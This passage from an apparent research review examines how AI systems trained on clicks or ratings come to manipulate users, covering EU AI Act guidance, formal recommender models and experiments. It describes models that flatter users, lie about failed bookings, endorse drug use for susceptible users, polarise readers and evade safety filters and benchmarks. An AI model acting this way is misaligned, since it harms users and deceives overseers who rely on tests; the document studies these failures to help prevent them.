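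"Objective" and "effect" are alternatives, so an unintended distortion can be enough. But a separate condition, about the techniques, uses the word "purposefully", which sounds as if it requires intent. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) interpret the word as covering techniques that are designed to undermine a person's free choice or "objectively aim" to do so. Neither the provider, the deployer (the organisation using the system) nor the system has to intend harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the prohibition applies without an intention to manipulate.

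The Commission says a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples, or because such techniques can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. The prohibition can cover both cases even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission also accepts that distorting behaviour may be an implicit objective of the system that nobody programmed. It extends the prohibition to influence that people notice but can't resist, so its position on covertness is closer to Klenk's than to that of Carroll and colleagues.

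Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, provided that the company supplying the system has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The guidelines don't define "incidental". If it means "by chance", the recommender's propaganda doesn't qualify, because training selected it for its effect. The company might answer that the propaganda was incidental to finding interesting videos. The exception depends on precautions under either reading, so what the company had done to prevent the harm would probably decide a dispute.

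The other conditions exclude many cases. A regulator does not have to prove that the system has already distorted anyone's behaviour, but it must show a plausible link between the technique, the decision and significant harm. The harm's severity and duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability matter. An evening lost to videos would be unlikely to qualify. The café owner's lost savings might qualify if the flattery had appreciably impaired her ability to judge the plan. Advertising and personalised recommendations are not manipulative in themselves.

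The version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 also covered both objective and effect, but Franklin and colleagues saw a further gap in it. They wanted it to protect preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change what people want now and affect what they do only much later. The final text still refers to behaviour, although the Commission includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs when it assesses whether a system has impaired people's decisions.

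These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court might give "purposefully" more weight, especially as the Commission itself says that the prohibitions should be read narrowly because of the large fines. These can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Other laws also differ on intent. Carroll and colleagues report that manipulating a financial market is an offence in the United States only if it is intentional, whereas British regulation does not require intent.

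### What remains of the designer's responsibility

Calling the recommender a manipulator does not excuse the people who built it. Pepp and colleagues regard the algorithm as the manipulator in the Instagram case, but they argue that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing such algorithms.

Under the guidelines, much depends on whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The Commission's example is a wellbeing chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some of them to exercise dangerously, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the prohibition applies even if the provider did not intend the harm. If a user becomes depressed because of events in her life that the provider could not have known about, it is not responsible in the same way.

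This standard leaves less room for ignorance than Baron's recklessness does, because it covers what the company could have foreseen, whether or not it did. The engineer's surprise would not be a complete defence. The Commission has now named feedback training as a route to manipulation, so companies that use it will find it harder to call the risk unforeseeable. Actual knowledge still matters under the neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerable people. The Commission does not automatically treat an inadvertently biased system as exploiting the poor, but it does if the provider knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and fails to correct it.

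The Commission encourages precautions such as openness about how a system operates, controls for users and adherence to industry standards. It does not ask that the system itself be able to represent or report how it achieves its goals. It says that a system's opacity may affect whether regulators can link a technique to a harm, but not which side this would favour. A company could benefit if nobody can show why its recommender works, but a regulator could treat the company's failure to investigate as a missing precaution.

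## How an objective comes to reward the exploitation of biases

A company can take precautions against a harm only if it has some idea of how training on clicks or ratings could cause it. Researchers have studied this with small formal models and simulations, where they can see every variable, including those no platform can measure. Their results are relevant to the argument's first two premises, which are that training on human reactions rewards a system for exploiting biases and that a system can do this without representing that it does so.

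### Preferences and mistakes leave the same record

A woman opens a video site at eleven at night, intending to watch one clip, but watches six. She may have enjoyed the evening, or autoplay may have kept her there when she would rather have slept. The site's log of her viewing is the same in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which measures how much each action in each situation is worth to her, and a planner *p*, which contains all her rationality and biases and turns *R* into behaviour. The result is her policy *π*, meaning what she does in every possible situation, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. They then ask whether an observer who knows *π* perfectly can work back to *R* and *p*.

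The observer can't work out what the woman values from her behaviour alone, because every reward function fits it. For any reward function *R*, some planner produces the observed behaviour *π*, even if that planner ignores *R*. She may value exactly what she does and plan perfectly, value the opposite and plan so badly that she always defeats her own aims, or value nothing and act from habit. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because she would behave the same way in every situation under all these accounts. A system that tried to act on her behalf would also risk a serious loss, since whatever it did, its loss under some reward function would be at least half the worst possible.

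Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such problems, doesn't work here either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that the three odd accounts of the woman are among the simplest available. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't even use simplicity to tell what she wants from its opposite. They argue that a realistic account would be longer because it would have to record details such as why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. This argument is informal, since nobody has formally defined a realistic account. The other results assume a reasonable programming language, because a sufficiently odd one could make any explanation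 short.

People regularly judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others value and how they go wrong, and that a machine would need some too. One example would be a rule that a viewer's regret the next morning counts against the evening's viewing.

A system that maximises clicks doesn't need such a rule, because it can predict and raise clicks using *π* alone. This makes the second premise plausible, though it doesn't show that any particular system lacks the distinction. A language model may well have learned how people make the distinction, because it learns from a great deal of text in which they describe their own and others' mistakes, but it can earn high ratings without using that knowledge.

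### A recommender that picks the worse video

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, apply these ideas to a simulated recommender. Every day it chooses one of 1,000 new videos for the same user, and it earns a point if she watches to the end. Each video has ten features, scored from 0 to 1. Five are things she may like, such as genre, storyline and characters, and the other five are tricks, such as cliff-hangers. The user has ten matching numbers, five for her tastes and five for her susceptibility to the tricks.

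Let Δ*R* be the distance between the video's content and her tastes, and Δ*p* the distance between its tricks and her susceptibilities. The probability that she watches the whole video is

exp(−Δ*R*² − Δ*p*²)

so a close match of either kind helps to hold her. Only her tastes affect what she gets out of it. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ*R*² to her, compared with whatever else she would have done, which means that she gains only if Δ*R*² is below 0.1.

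Suppose that the day's choice comes down to two videos.

| Video | Δ*R*² | Δ*p*² | Chance of a full watch | Value to the user if she watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.52 | +5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | −20 |

Video A suits her well, but its tricks don't work on her. Video B suits her poorly, but its tricks work very well on her. The system picks B. On average, offering her A would have made her about 2.6 points better off, while offering her B makes her about 14 points worse off.

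To make this choice, the system needs only the sum of the two squared distances, which is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. If someone swapped the labels "taste" and "susceptibility", it would choose the same video. Five of its ten numbers about the user describe weaknesses, but it doesn't need that information to choose. Among the versions of the flattering assistant, it most resembles the predictor, which also doesn't separate pleasing people from informing them.

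Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew all ten numbers about its user got her to finish about 77% of its videos, and its choices were worth about −2.4 to her. They compared it with an "aligned" recommender, which always chose the video closest to the user's tastes. Users finished about 46% of its videos, but its choices were worth about +3. Both recommenders knew the user's tastes, so the difference comes from what they maximised.

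A third recommender started with no information about its user. It generated a thousand random users, gave more weight to those who would have finished and abandoned the same videos as the real user, and picked the video that this weighted group was most likely to finish. Its success rate began below 40% and rose as it learned, while its choices moved towards those of the fully informed recommender. It learned which tricks worked on the user from her viewing record, in the same way as it learned her tastes, as the first premise claims.

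Two more recommenders each started with half the information, one with the user's tastes and the other with her susceptibilities. They got equally many full watches, because the formula treats both kinds of feature alike, but they did different amounts of harm. The one given her tastes at first did the least harm of all the click-driven systems, then became more harmful as it learned her susceptibilities. The one given her susceptibilities at first exploited them as much as it could, then did less harm once it had learned something about her tastes.

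Gorman and Armstrong conclude that human irrationalities are more dangerous for an AI system to know than human values, and they intend this to hold "whatever the power and knowledge of the AI". They reason that a system that knows only what people value has to offer them something good to achieve its goals, whereas a system that knows only their weaknesses can only use those weaknesses.

The simulation supports a narrower claim. The two half-informed recommenders behaved more and more alike as they learned, so what they knew at the start mattered mainly early on. Knowing users' susceptibilities was more harmful than knowing their tastes because the formula for the user's value leaves susceptibilities out. Because the model is symmetrical, it can't show whether real people's susceptibilities are easier to discover than their tastes or have more influence on what they watch.

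Other assumptions limit what the numbers mean. The recommenders start with a correct model of how tastes and tricks combine, which a real system would have to learn. The user never changes and never leaves, although Gorman and Armstrong point out that a real person who suspected exploitation might try to avoid it. The figure of −2.4 depends on the value they chose for her other activities, and a lower value could have made it positive. The direction of the effect is less sensitive to such choices. If two things raise the objective and only one of them benefits the user, a system that maximises the objective will sometimes give up the benefit to get more of the other.

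Gorman and Armstrong also mention a field experiment in which some clicks came from people who were struggling to find what they wanted. An objective of maximising clicks would have rewarded a system for keeping these people from finding it.

### Incentives to change people

The simulated recommender leaves its user unchanged, but a system could also score higher on its objective by changing people so that they become easier to please or predict. Researchers often use causal influence diagrams to check whether a training setup rewards this. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for the utility it maximises, and circles for everything else.

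Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's clicks directly. They also affect her opinions, which in turn affect her clicks. To say when the system has a reason to influence her opinions, they define an instrumental control incentive. Let *U* be the clicks, *X* her opinions and *d* some choice of posts. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

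E(*U*, with *X* at its value under *d*) ≠ E(*U*)

where E is the expected value given what the system observes. The left side imagines that she sees the posts the system actually chose but holds the opinions that *d* would have given her. If this changes the number of clicks, her opinions are a tool for getting clicks.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the utility. In their example, the chain runs from posts to opinions to clicks. It may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so posts that stir up strong feelings could lead to more clicks. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect her clicks, but there is no incentive to control them because the posts can't change them. The definition also leaves out side effects. If the café's losses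 don't influence the assistant's ratings, the assistant has no instrumental control incentive to cause them, even if every optimal policy causes them.

A diagram shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and its conclusion is reliable only if the arrows are correct. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds that the absence of an incentive means little if another variable acts as a proxy. Suppose a user's opinions don't affect her clicks but her anger does. The diagram would then show no incentive to control her opinions, yet posts chosen to make her angry might still change them. An earlier analysis had judged one recommender safe because its diagram contained no incentive to control the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that, on one plausible reading of how the designers obtained their model of the user, the recommender would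 still adapt its posts to the way those posts influence her.

### Why the time horizon matters

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, extend the analysis to a series of recommendations. They add a variable *θ* to the diagram for the opinions and interests that the system's records don't capture. To show why it is needed, they describe two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

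The relevant chain is

*A*₁ → *θ*₂ → *S*₃ → *R*₂

The first recommendation, *A*₁, changes the user's opinions at the next step, *θ*₂. Those opinions affect her response to the second recommendation. Her response, which the system records in *S*₃, determines the second reward, *R*₂. The change in her opinions doesn't affect the first reward. A system therefore has an instrumental control incentive to change her opinions if it maximises the sum of its rewards, but not if it maximises only the reward from its current recommendation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of addiction, which a recommender can't cause in a single step but might cause over many.

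Gorman and Armstrong's recommender considered only one video at a time, and it still exploited its user's susceptibilities. A short horizon removes the reward for creating a weakness, but not for exploiting one that already exists.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also simulated a system with a longer horizon. It made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user had a probability of clicking on articles from each source, and seeing articles from the opposing side raised the probability for their own side, up to a maximum of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, though they stress that their version is greatly simplified.

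The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After training, it treated left-leaning users in roughly three phases. In the first quarter of the session, it tried out centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter, it recommended mainly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. It then recommended mostly left-wing articles to the users, who had by now become more partisan. Right-leaning users got the reverse. The centrist user, whom the recommender could not effectively polarise, got articles that matched her initial preferences. The same phases appeared with partisan users who had not been part of the training.

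The system produced what looks like a planned campaign while observing only six counts: for each source, how many articles it had recommended and how many of those the user had clicked on. It had no variable for her opinions. It had learned, without needing an explanation, that right-wing articles lead to more clicks in the long run after certain combinations of counts. By the formal definitions of intent, applied to its own model, it did not intend to polarise anyone. The simulation is good evidence that the second premise is possible, even for a strategy that takes many steps and reduces clicks at first.

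The result is much weaker evidence about real platforms. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into their simulated users, and they deliberately chose a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy given enough training. The result therefore shows that polarising users increases the reward in this simulation, and that a system with no concept of opinion can learn to do it. The increase may have been small. A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then kept to whichever source had done best, achieved a similar total reward.

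The small difference helps explain why a system may not act on an incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering with users "learnable" if the system could gain by changing their opinions. They say that a system "exploits" it only if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations did not change preferences. Industrial-scale recommenders that learn by reinforcement mostly use deep Q-learning, which replaces the list of estimates with a neural network and is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided it because it might have settled on a harmless policy even when a harmful one would have earned more reward. Some real recommenders may be harmless for the same reason, in which case a better learning method could make them harmful without any change to their objective.

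### How selection can defeat short-sightedness

If only far-sighted systems gain by changing people, a designer might try to prevent this by making the system short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether this is reliable. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives that is caused by the system's own outputs. For example, a recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, or by changing who its users are and what they like until they are easy to predict.

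Krueger and colleagues call an incentive revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would tend to acquire the rewarded behaviour, and hidden otherwise. Making a learner short-sighted is supposed to hide the incentive to change users without removing it.

They then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems in which several learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trains on its immediate results, but the procedure also selects among learners by their performance at the end of each interval.

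One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so a learner that always defects gets −½ per round and one that always cooperates gets 0. A short-sighted learner should defect, and the short-sighted learners almost always did when trained without population-based training. They often learned to cooperate when it was used, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short. A learner that happened to be cooperating benefited from its earlier cooperation when its performance was measured, so the procedure tended to copy it. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it has the same structure as showing a user something she won't click on today to make her more predictable tomorrow.

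Krueger and colleagues also found a failure that involved no selection among learners. They trained a Q-learning system to ignore future rewards entirely and had it make an occasional random move. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. They attribute this to such a system's tendency to repeat its moves. Most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when scores were high, and most of its experience of defecting came just after it had defected, when scores were low. Its past moves therefore affected the average score it saw for each option, making cooperating look about as good as defecting even though the system did not look ahead.

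Krueger and colleagues' last experiment simulated a news site. Showing an article to one type of user made that type more interested in the article's topic. Users also visited more often if the top article interested them and less often if it didn't. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article the current user would click on. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, using 20 learners and a selection step after every ten rounds, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

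Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up the change in who used the site. After a few hundred rounds, a single type of user typically dominated the audience. Nobody had altered the objective, and no individual learner had been given a longer horizon. The selection procedure used only each learner's accuracy, so it could not distinguish a learner that had predicted its users well from one that had changed them.

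Some of this drift would have happened anyway. On Krueger and colleagues' simulated site, every recommendation changes people's interests. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reran the simulation and found that even random recommendations caused some drift. More accurate recommenders also show people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift with or without an incentive to cause it.

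Two findings suggest that the incentive still contributed. Krueger and colleagues compared equally accurate recommenders and found that those from population-based training changed their users more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. When Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive from the score used for selection, users' interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

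The 60% threshold is specific to this simulation, but it illustrates how a test on a weak recommender could miss an effect that appears in a stronger one. Selection among recommenders can also happen outside population-based training. A company that trains several short-sighted recommenders, runs each for a month and keeps the one with the best engagement figures is applying a similar procedure by hand. Krueger and colleagues did not study that case, but if their result carries over, the company would in effect be optimising over a longer horizon than the one written into each recommender's objective.

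## Evidence that training finds human weaknesses

Simulated recommenders show that training can lead a system to exploit biases, but their users are formulas. Three experiments come closer to real systems and real people, though each has a limitation. One team trained small networks against a model of human choice and then tested them on people. Another trained language models on users' ratings, but other language models played the users. In the third, people talked to a language model instructed to manipulate them, but the experiment involved no training.

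### Steering choices in simple tasks

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first trained a neural network to predict people's next choice in a simple task, using records of people who had done the task under normal conditions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, against the first, which stood in for a person because training on real people would have taken far too long. They then tested the adversary on new participants.

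In one task, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, earning a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

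Dezfouli and colleagues ran simulations to find out how the adversary did this. It often began by rewarding the target square repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on that square, the adversary used up the other square's rewards when that person was unlikely to collect them. Some simulated people tried the other square, got nothing and went back to the target. The adversary then put a reward on the square they had just left.

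These tactics were specific to human behaviour. An adversary that the team trained against a Q-learning algorithm steered that algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time, but steered the simulated person there only 58.1% of the time.

In another task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake.

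This second adversary is a clear example of an unaware system. Its only inputs were the current trial number and how many shapes of each kind it had already shown. It received no information about the participant and had no variable for attention or tiredness. The adversary in the first task received the simulated person's internal state and the probability of each choice, so it resembles the predictor version of the flattering assistant.

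Nobody told either adversary about a human bias. The experiments therefore show that a system can exploit weaknesses without representing them, and that its designers may have to work out afterwards how it succeeded. But the researchers intended to steer people and cause errors, so the experiments aren't evidence of unintended harm.

A third task suggests the method doesn't depend on a hostile aim. Participants received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. When its objective was its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When its objective was equal earnings, it narrowed the gap between the players' earnings. A shop owner could use the same method to time discounts, with sales as the objective,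 without seeing the shop as anyone's adversary.

More recently, *Attractor Inversion* examined how this kind of steering works by modelling the choice task and the key-pressing task with a much smaller network, which has only four hidden units and is easier to interpret. The analysis suggests that adversaries change the overall pattern of people's responses, including the state towards which people drift when they receive no reward, rather than manipulating one choice at a time. If so, an auditor who looked at single trials could miss the steering, and the paper proposes a method for auditing whole reward schedules.

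### A chatbot trained on its users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a case much closer to the café owner's assistant. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training, and trained it to get high ratings from simulated users. These users were also language models, and they rated its answers from 1 to 10.

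After each round of conversations, the team adjusted the model to make the best-rated sixteenth more likely and the worst-rated sixteenth less likely. This method suits real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it doesn't need two answers to the same question. The team repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising, and they never instructed the model to manipulate anyone.

They tried this in four settings:

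- Therapy: Users wanted to do something harmful and gave high ratings to a chatbot that approved. A chef recovering from heroin addiction asked about taking a small dose before a critic's visit, and the trained model called it a great idea.
- Booking: The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error message. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to go after all.
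- Advice: Users were unsure about a risky action, such as skipping the medication that protects a transplanted organ. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
- Politics: Users asked questions that hinted at their own views. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme ones.

Before this training, the model behaved acceptably almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Three models from another family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The behaviour could also spread to new situations. A model trained only on the advice conversations lied about bookings, where its average rating was 7.7, against 2.9 for the original model.

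The researchers deliberately built users who rewarded harmful answers. But the objective was user satisfaction, which a company might well choose. The model found the harmful answers through random variation in its output, despite safety training that discouraged them. This supports the argument's first premise, that training on human reactions rewards whatever improves those reactions. It is less clear whether the model was also unaware of how it reached its goal.

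### Singling out susceptible users

Few real people would reward a therapy chatbot for recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers and the rest preferred sound advice. The model also received notes about each user, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep. The notes described the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

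The trained model behaved well with most users and harmfully with susceptible ones. In one comparison, a restaurant owner called Mateo sends the same message about losing his temper with his staff and his wife, but the model gets different notes about him. When the notes describe him as open to feedback, the model praises his honesty and suggests looking for the causes of his anger. When they describe him as someone who considers the chatbot infallible, it blames his staff and family and tells him to yell at them more often.

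A company that monitored only the ratings would have seen them improve. The average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5 among susceptible users and from 6.8 to 7.1 among the others. A model trained entirely on susceptible users received an average rating of 8.6 from them, so the targeting achieved only about half of the possible gain in their ratings.

The notes came close to stating who was susceptible, so the team tried weaker clues and made half the users susceptible. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster than with the notes about gullibility. A favourite colour doesn't explain why someone would welcome bad advice, so the model could target these users without understanding their weakness. This is the best evidence in the study for the argument's second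 premise.

The model was worse at telling susceptible users from others when the clues were subtler. When users' opening messages differed only slightly, it struggled until it had seen a second message. When the opening messages were identical, it could still learn from the second message which users were susceptible. In these two versions, about 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

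These follow-up results may not carry over to a population with only 2% susceptible users. Let *q* be the share of susceptible users among those who look alike to the model. If a harmful answer gains *G* rating points with a susceptible user and loses *L* with anyone else, it raises the average rating only if

*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The average ratings give a rough estimate. Compared with the original model, the one trained entirely on susceptible users gained about 4.3 points with them and lost about 5.4 with the others, so *q* would have to exceed 0.55. If half of all users are susceptible, a weak clue is enough. If only 2% are, the clue must be about 60 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. The notes about gullibility probably met this standard, but a slight difference in wording probably would not.

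Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can learn weaknesses that raters share, but not those of a particular rater. A chatbot that remembers its users and learns from their ratings has information about each user and an incentive to treat them differently.

### What the model wrote in its scratchpad

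The team took a model trained in the therapy setting with 10% susceptible users and, to see how it reasoned, gave it a scratchpad where it could plan its answers without the user seeing. One user, Pedro, asked about taking methamphetamine to get through a week of work. When the notes described him as susceptible, the model planned to justify his drug use and avoid mentioning the consequences. It wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. When the notes described him as willing to examine his addiction, it planned to remind him of the dangers.

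The first plan reads like the work of a system that knows how it is influencing Pedro, but the model may have invented the motive under pressure. With milder instructions, it had produced only vague claims that its advice would benefit the user, so the researchers told it to keep asking why it had its goals until it reached the root of its motivation. The plan also doesn't mention ratings, which the training had increased.

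The model almost always justified its harmful answers by appealing to the user's wellbeing, even when this made no sense. In one test, it recommended the drug even though, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain it would kill the user. In one scratchpad, it reversed the warning and wrote that the user would die without the drug. It rarely wrote openly about exploiting a user's vulnerabilities. Yet when the researchers asked whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it answered that it was not.

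Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). They suggest that training changed the model's explanations to fit the behaviour it rewarded. They don't treat the scratchpads as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its answer. They discussed selected examples and did not measure how often each kind of reasoning occurred.

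Adding a scratchpad could change the model's behaviour. In the booking setting, a model trained with one didn't make up booking information, although it still didn't mention the error. An investigator who asks a model to write down its reasoning may therefore be studying a somewhat different strategy from the one it would otherwise use.

The study shows that a model can learn to manipulate without being told to, but it doesn't establish whether the model was unaware. The experiment with favourite colours shows that a model can behave this way without understanding people's weaknesses, while the scratchpads show that the model could describe a manipulative plan. Neither result shows which process produced the model's ordinary answers.

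### How standard tests and filters performed

Williams and colleagues tested their models on three public tests, in which higher scores are worse. The first measures how far a user's stated opinion changes the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures whether the model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution depends on what the user says about the work. In the third, the model completes sentences, and the score reflects how often the results are toxic.

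| Model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on user ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of its users scored about the same as the original, which is unsurprising because the test questions didn't include the notes that set off its harmful behaviour. The result in the last row is more worrying. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training made the model look safer than the original on every test but did little to reduce the harmful answers in therapy conversations.

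The team also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter left mostly borderline examples, and the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from them.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely confirming bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. When one user wondered whether subtitles would be tiring at a film festival, it agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error messages and that hiding errors was deceptive. A customer would probably discover a false confirmation on arrival, but someone who had decided to stay at home might never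 learn that the booking system had failed.

### People talking to an agent with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 participants that tested how easily a language model can sway people. Each participant considered three hypothetical situations, either purchases such as a fitness tracker or emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent for at least ten turns.

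All the agents ran on GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. A second agent had a covert goal. Its instructions offered it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A third agent had the same goal and also received a list of established psychological tactics. The points were not used to train the model.

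| Agent | Harmful shift, purchases | Harmful shift, emotional problems | Suspected a motive, purchases | Suspected a motive, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Covert goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Covert goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

A harmful shift means the participant moved from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a covert goal, but the difference between the two agents is large in both sets of figures.

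The explicit tactics did not increase the rate of harmful shifts. Relative to the neutral agent, ratings for the promoted option rose more with the list of tactics than without it in purchases (0.68 against 0.48 standard deviations), but less in emotional problems (0.34 against 0.56). The tactics may also have made the agent more conspicuous, since more participants mentioned a possible hidden motive in the purchasing conversations. Nobody asked them about this directly, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

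Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, but their trial provides little evidence about how well an agent would do without any knowledge of biases. Both agents were told to use people's weaknesses, and only one had a list of techniques. The agent without the list was told to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. It also received the results of a personality test, and GPT-4o had presumably learned a good deal about manipulation from its training data.

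The trial shows how people respond when a system exploits their weaknesses. It is not an example of manipulation that the system was unaware of or that its designers did not intend, because both manipulative agents had instructions to pursue harmful outcomes and hide their goals. At least three-quarters of participants in every group described their agent as helpful. The agent with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. In emotional conversations, 45.8% of its responses tried to make the user feel good and 5.1% used guilt trips. Training on approval ratings could plausibly favour the same pleasant tactics, though this trial did not test that.

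### Do simulated users and short tasks exaggerate the effect?

Dezfouli and colleagues' choice task gives some idea of how much results from simulated users can overstate the effect on real people. Their adversary steered the simulated person to the target square 76.4% of the time, but real people only 70%. Measured from the 50% baseline, the effect was about a quarter smaller in real people. The conditions were favourable for an accurate simulation, because it had learned from 484 people doing the same task.

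Williams and colleagues' simulated users had no such basis in data. They were language models instructed to play a certain kind of person, so they could differ much more from real users. The researchers acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails and a harmful action that always leads to better ratings are unrealistic. They argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users reward harmful answers. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that most users are sensible, but it leaves open how many users would reward such answers and whether a model could identify them.

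Some evidence comes from outside the simulations. Participants in Cheng's experiments preferred flattering answers, though about ordinary disputes, not drug use. Williams and colleagues cite a study of human evaluators by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects at lower stakes. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide. The chatbot's messages resembled the behaviour in the simulations, but a few cases can't show that the training caused it.

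Short tasks could exaggerate the effect because participants have little reason to resist. Pressing the left or the right square hardly matters to them, and Sabour's participants were choosing imaginary products for an imaginary customer. A conversation of one or two turns also ends before the user can find out that there is no hotel room. In real use, the user could find out and give a bad rating, which would make the lie less rewarding.

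On the other hand, Sabour's team excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, who may have been easier to influence. Longer interactions could also give a system time to change what people want. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, which didn't make the models much more harmful than training over one or two. But the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence that long conversations are safe.

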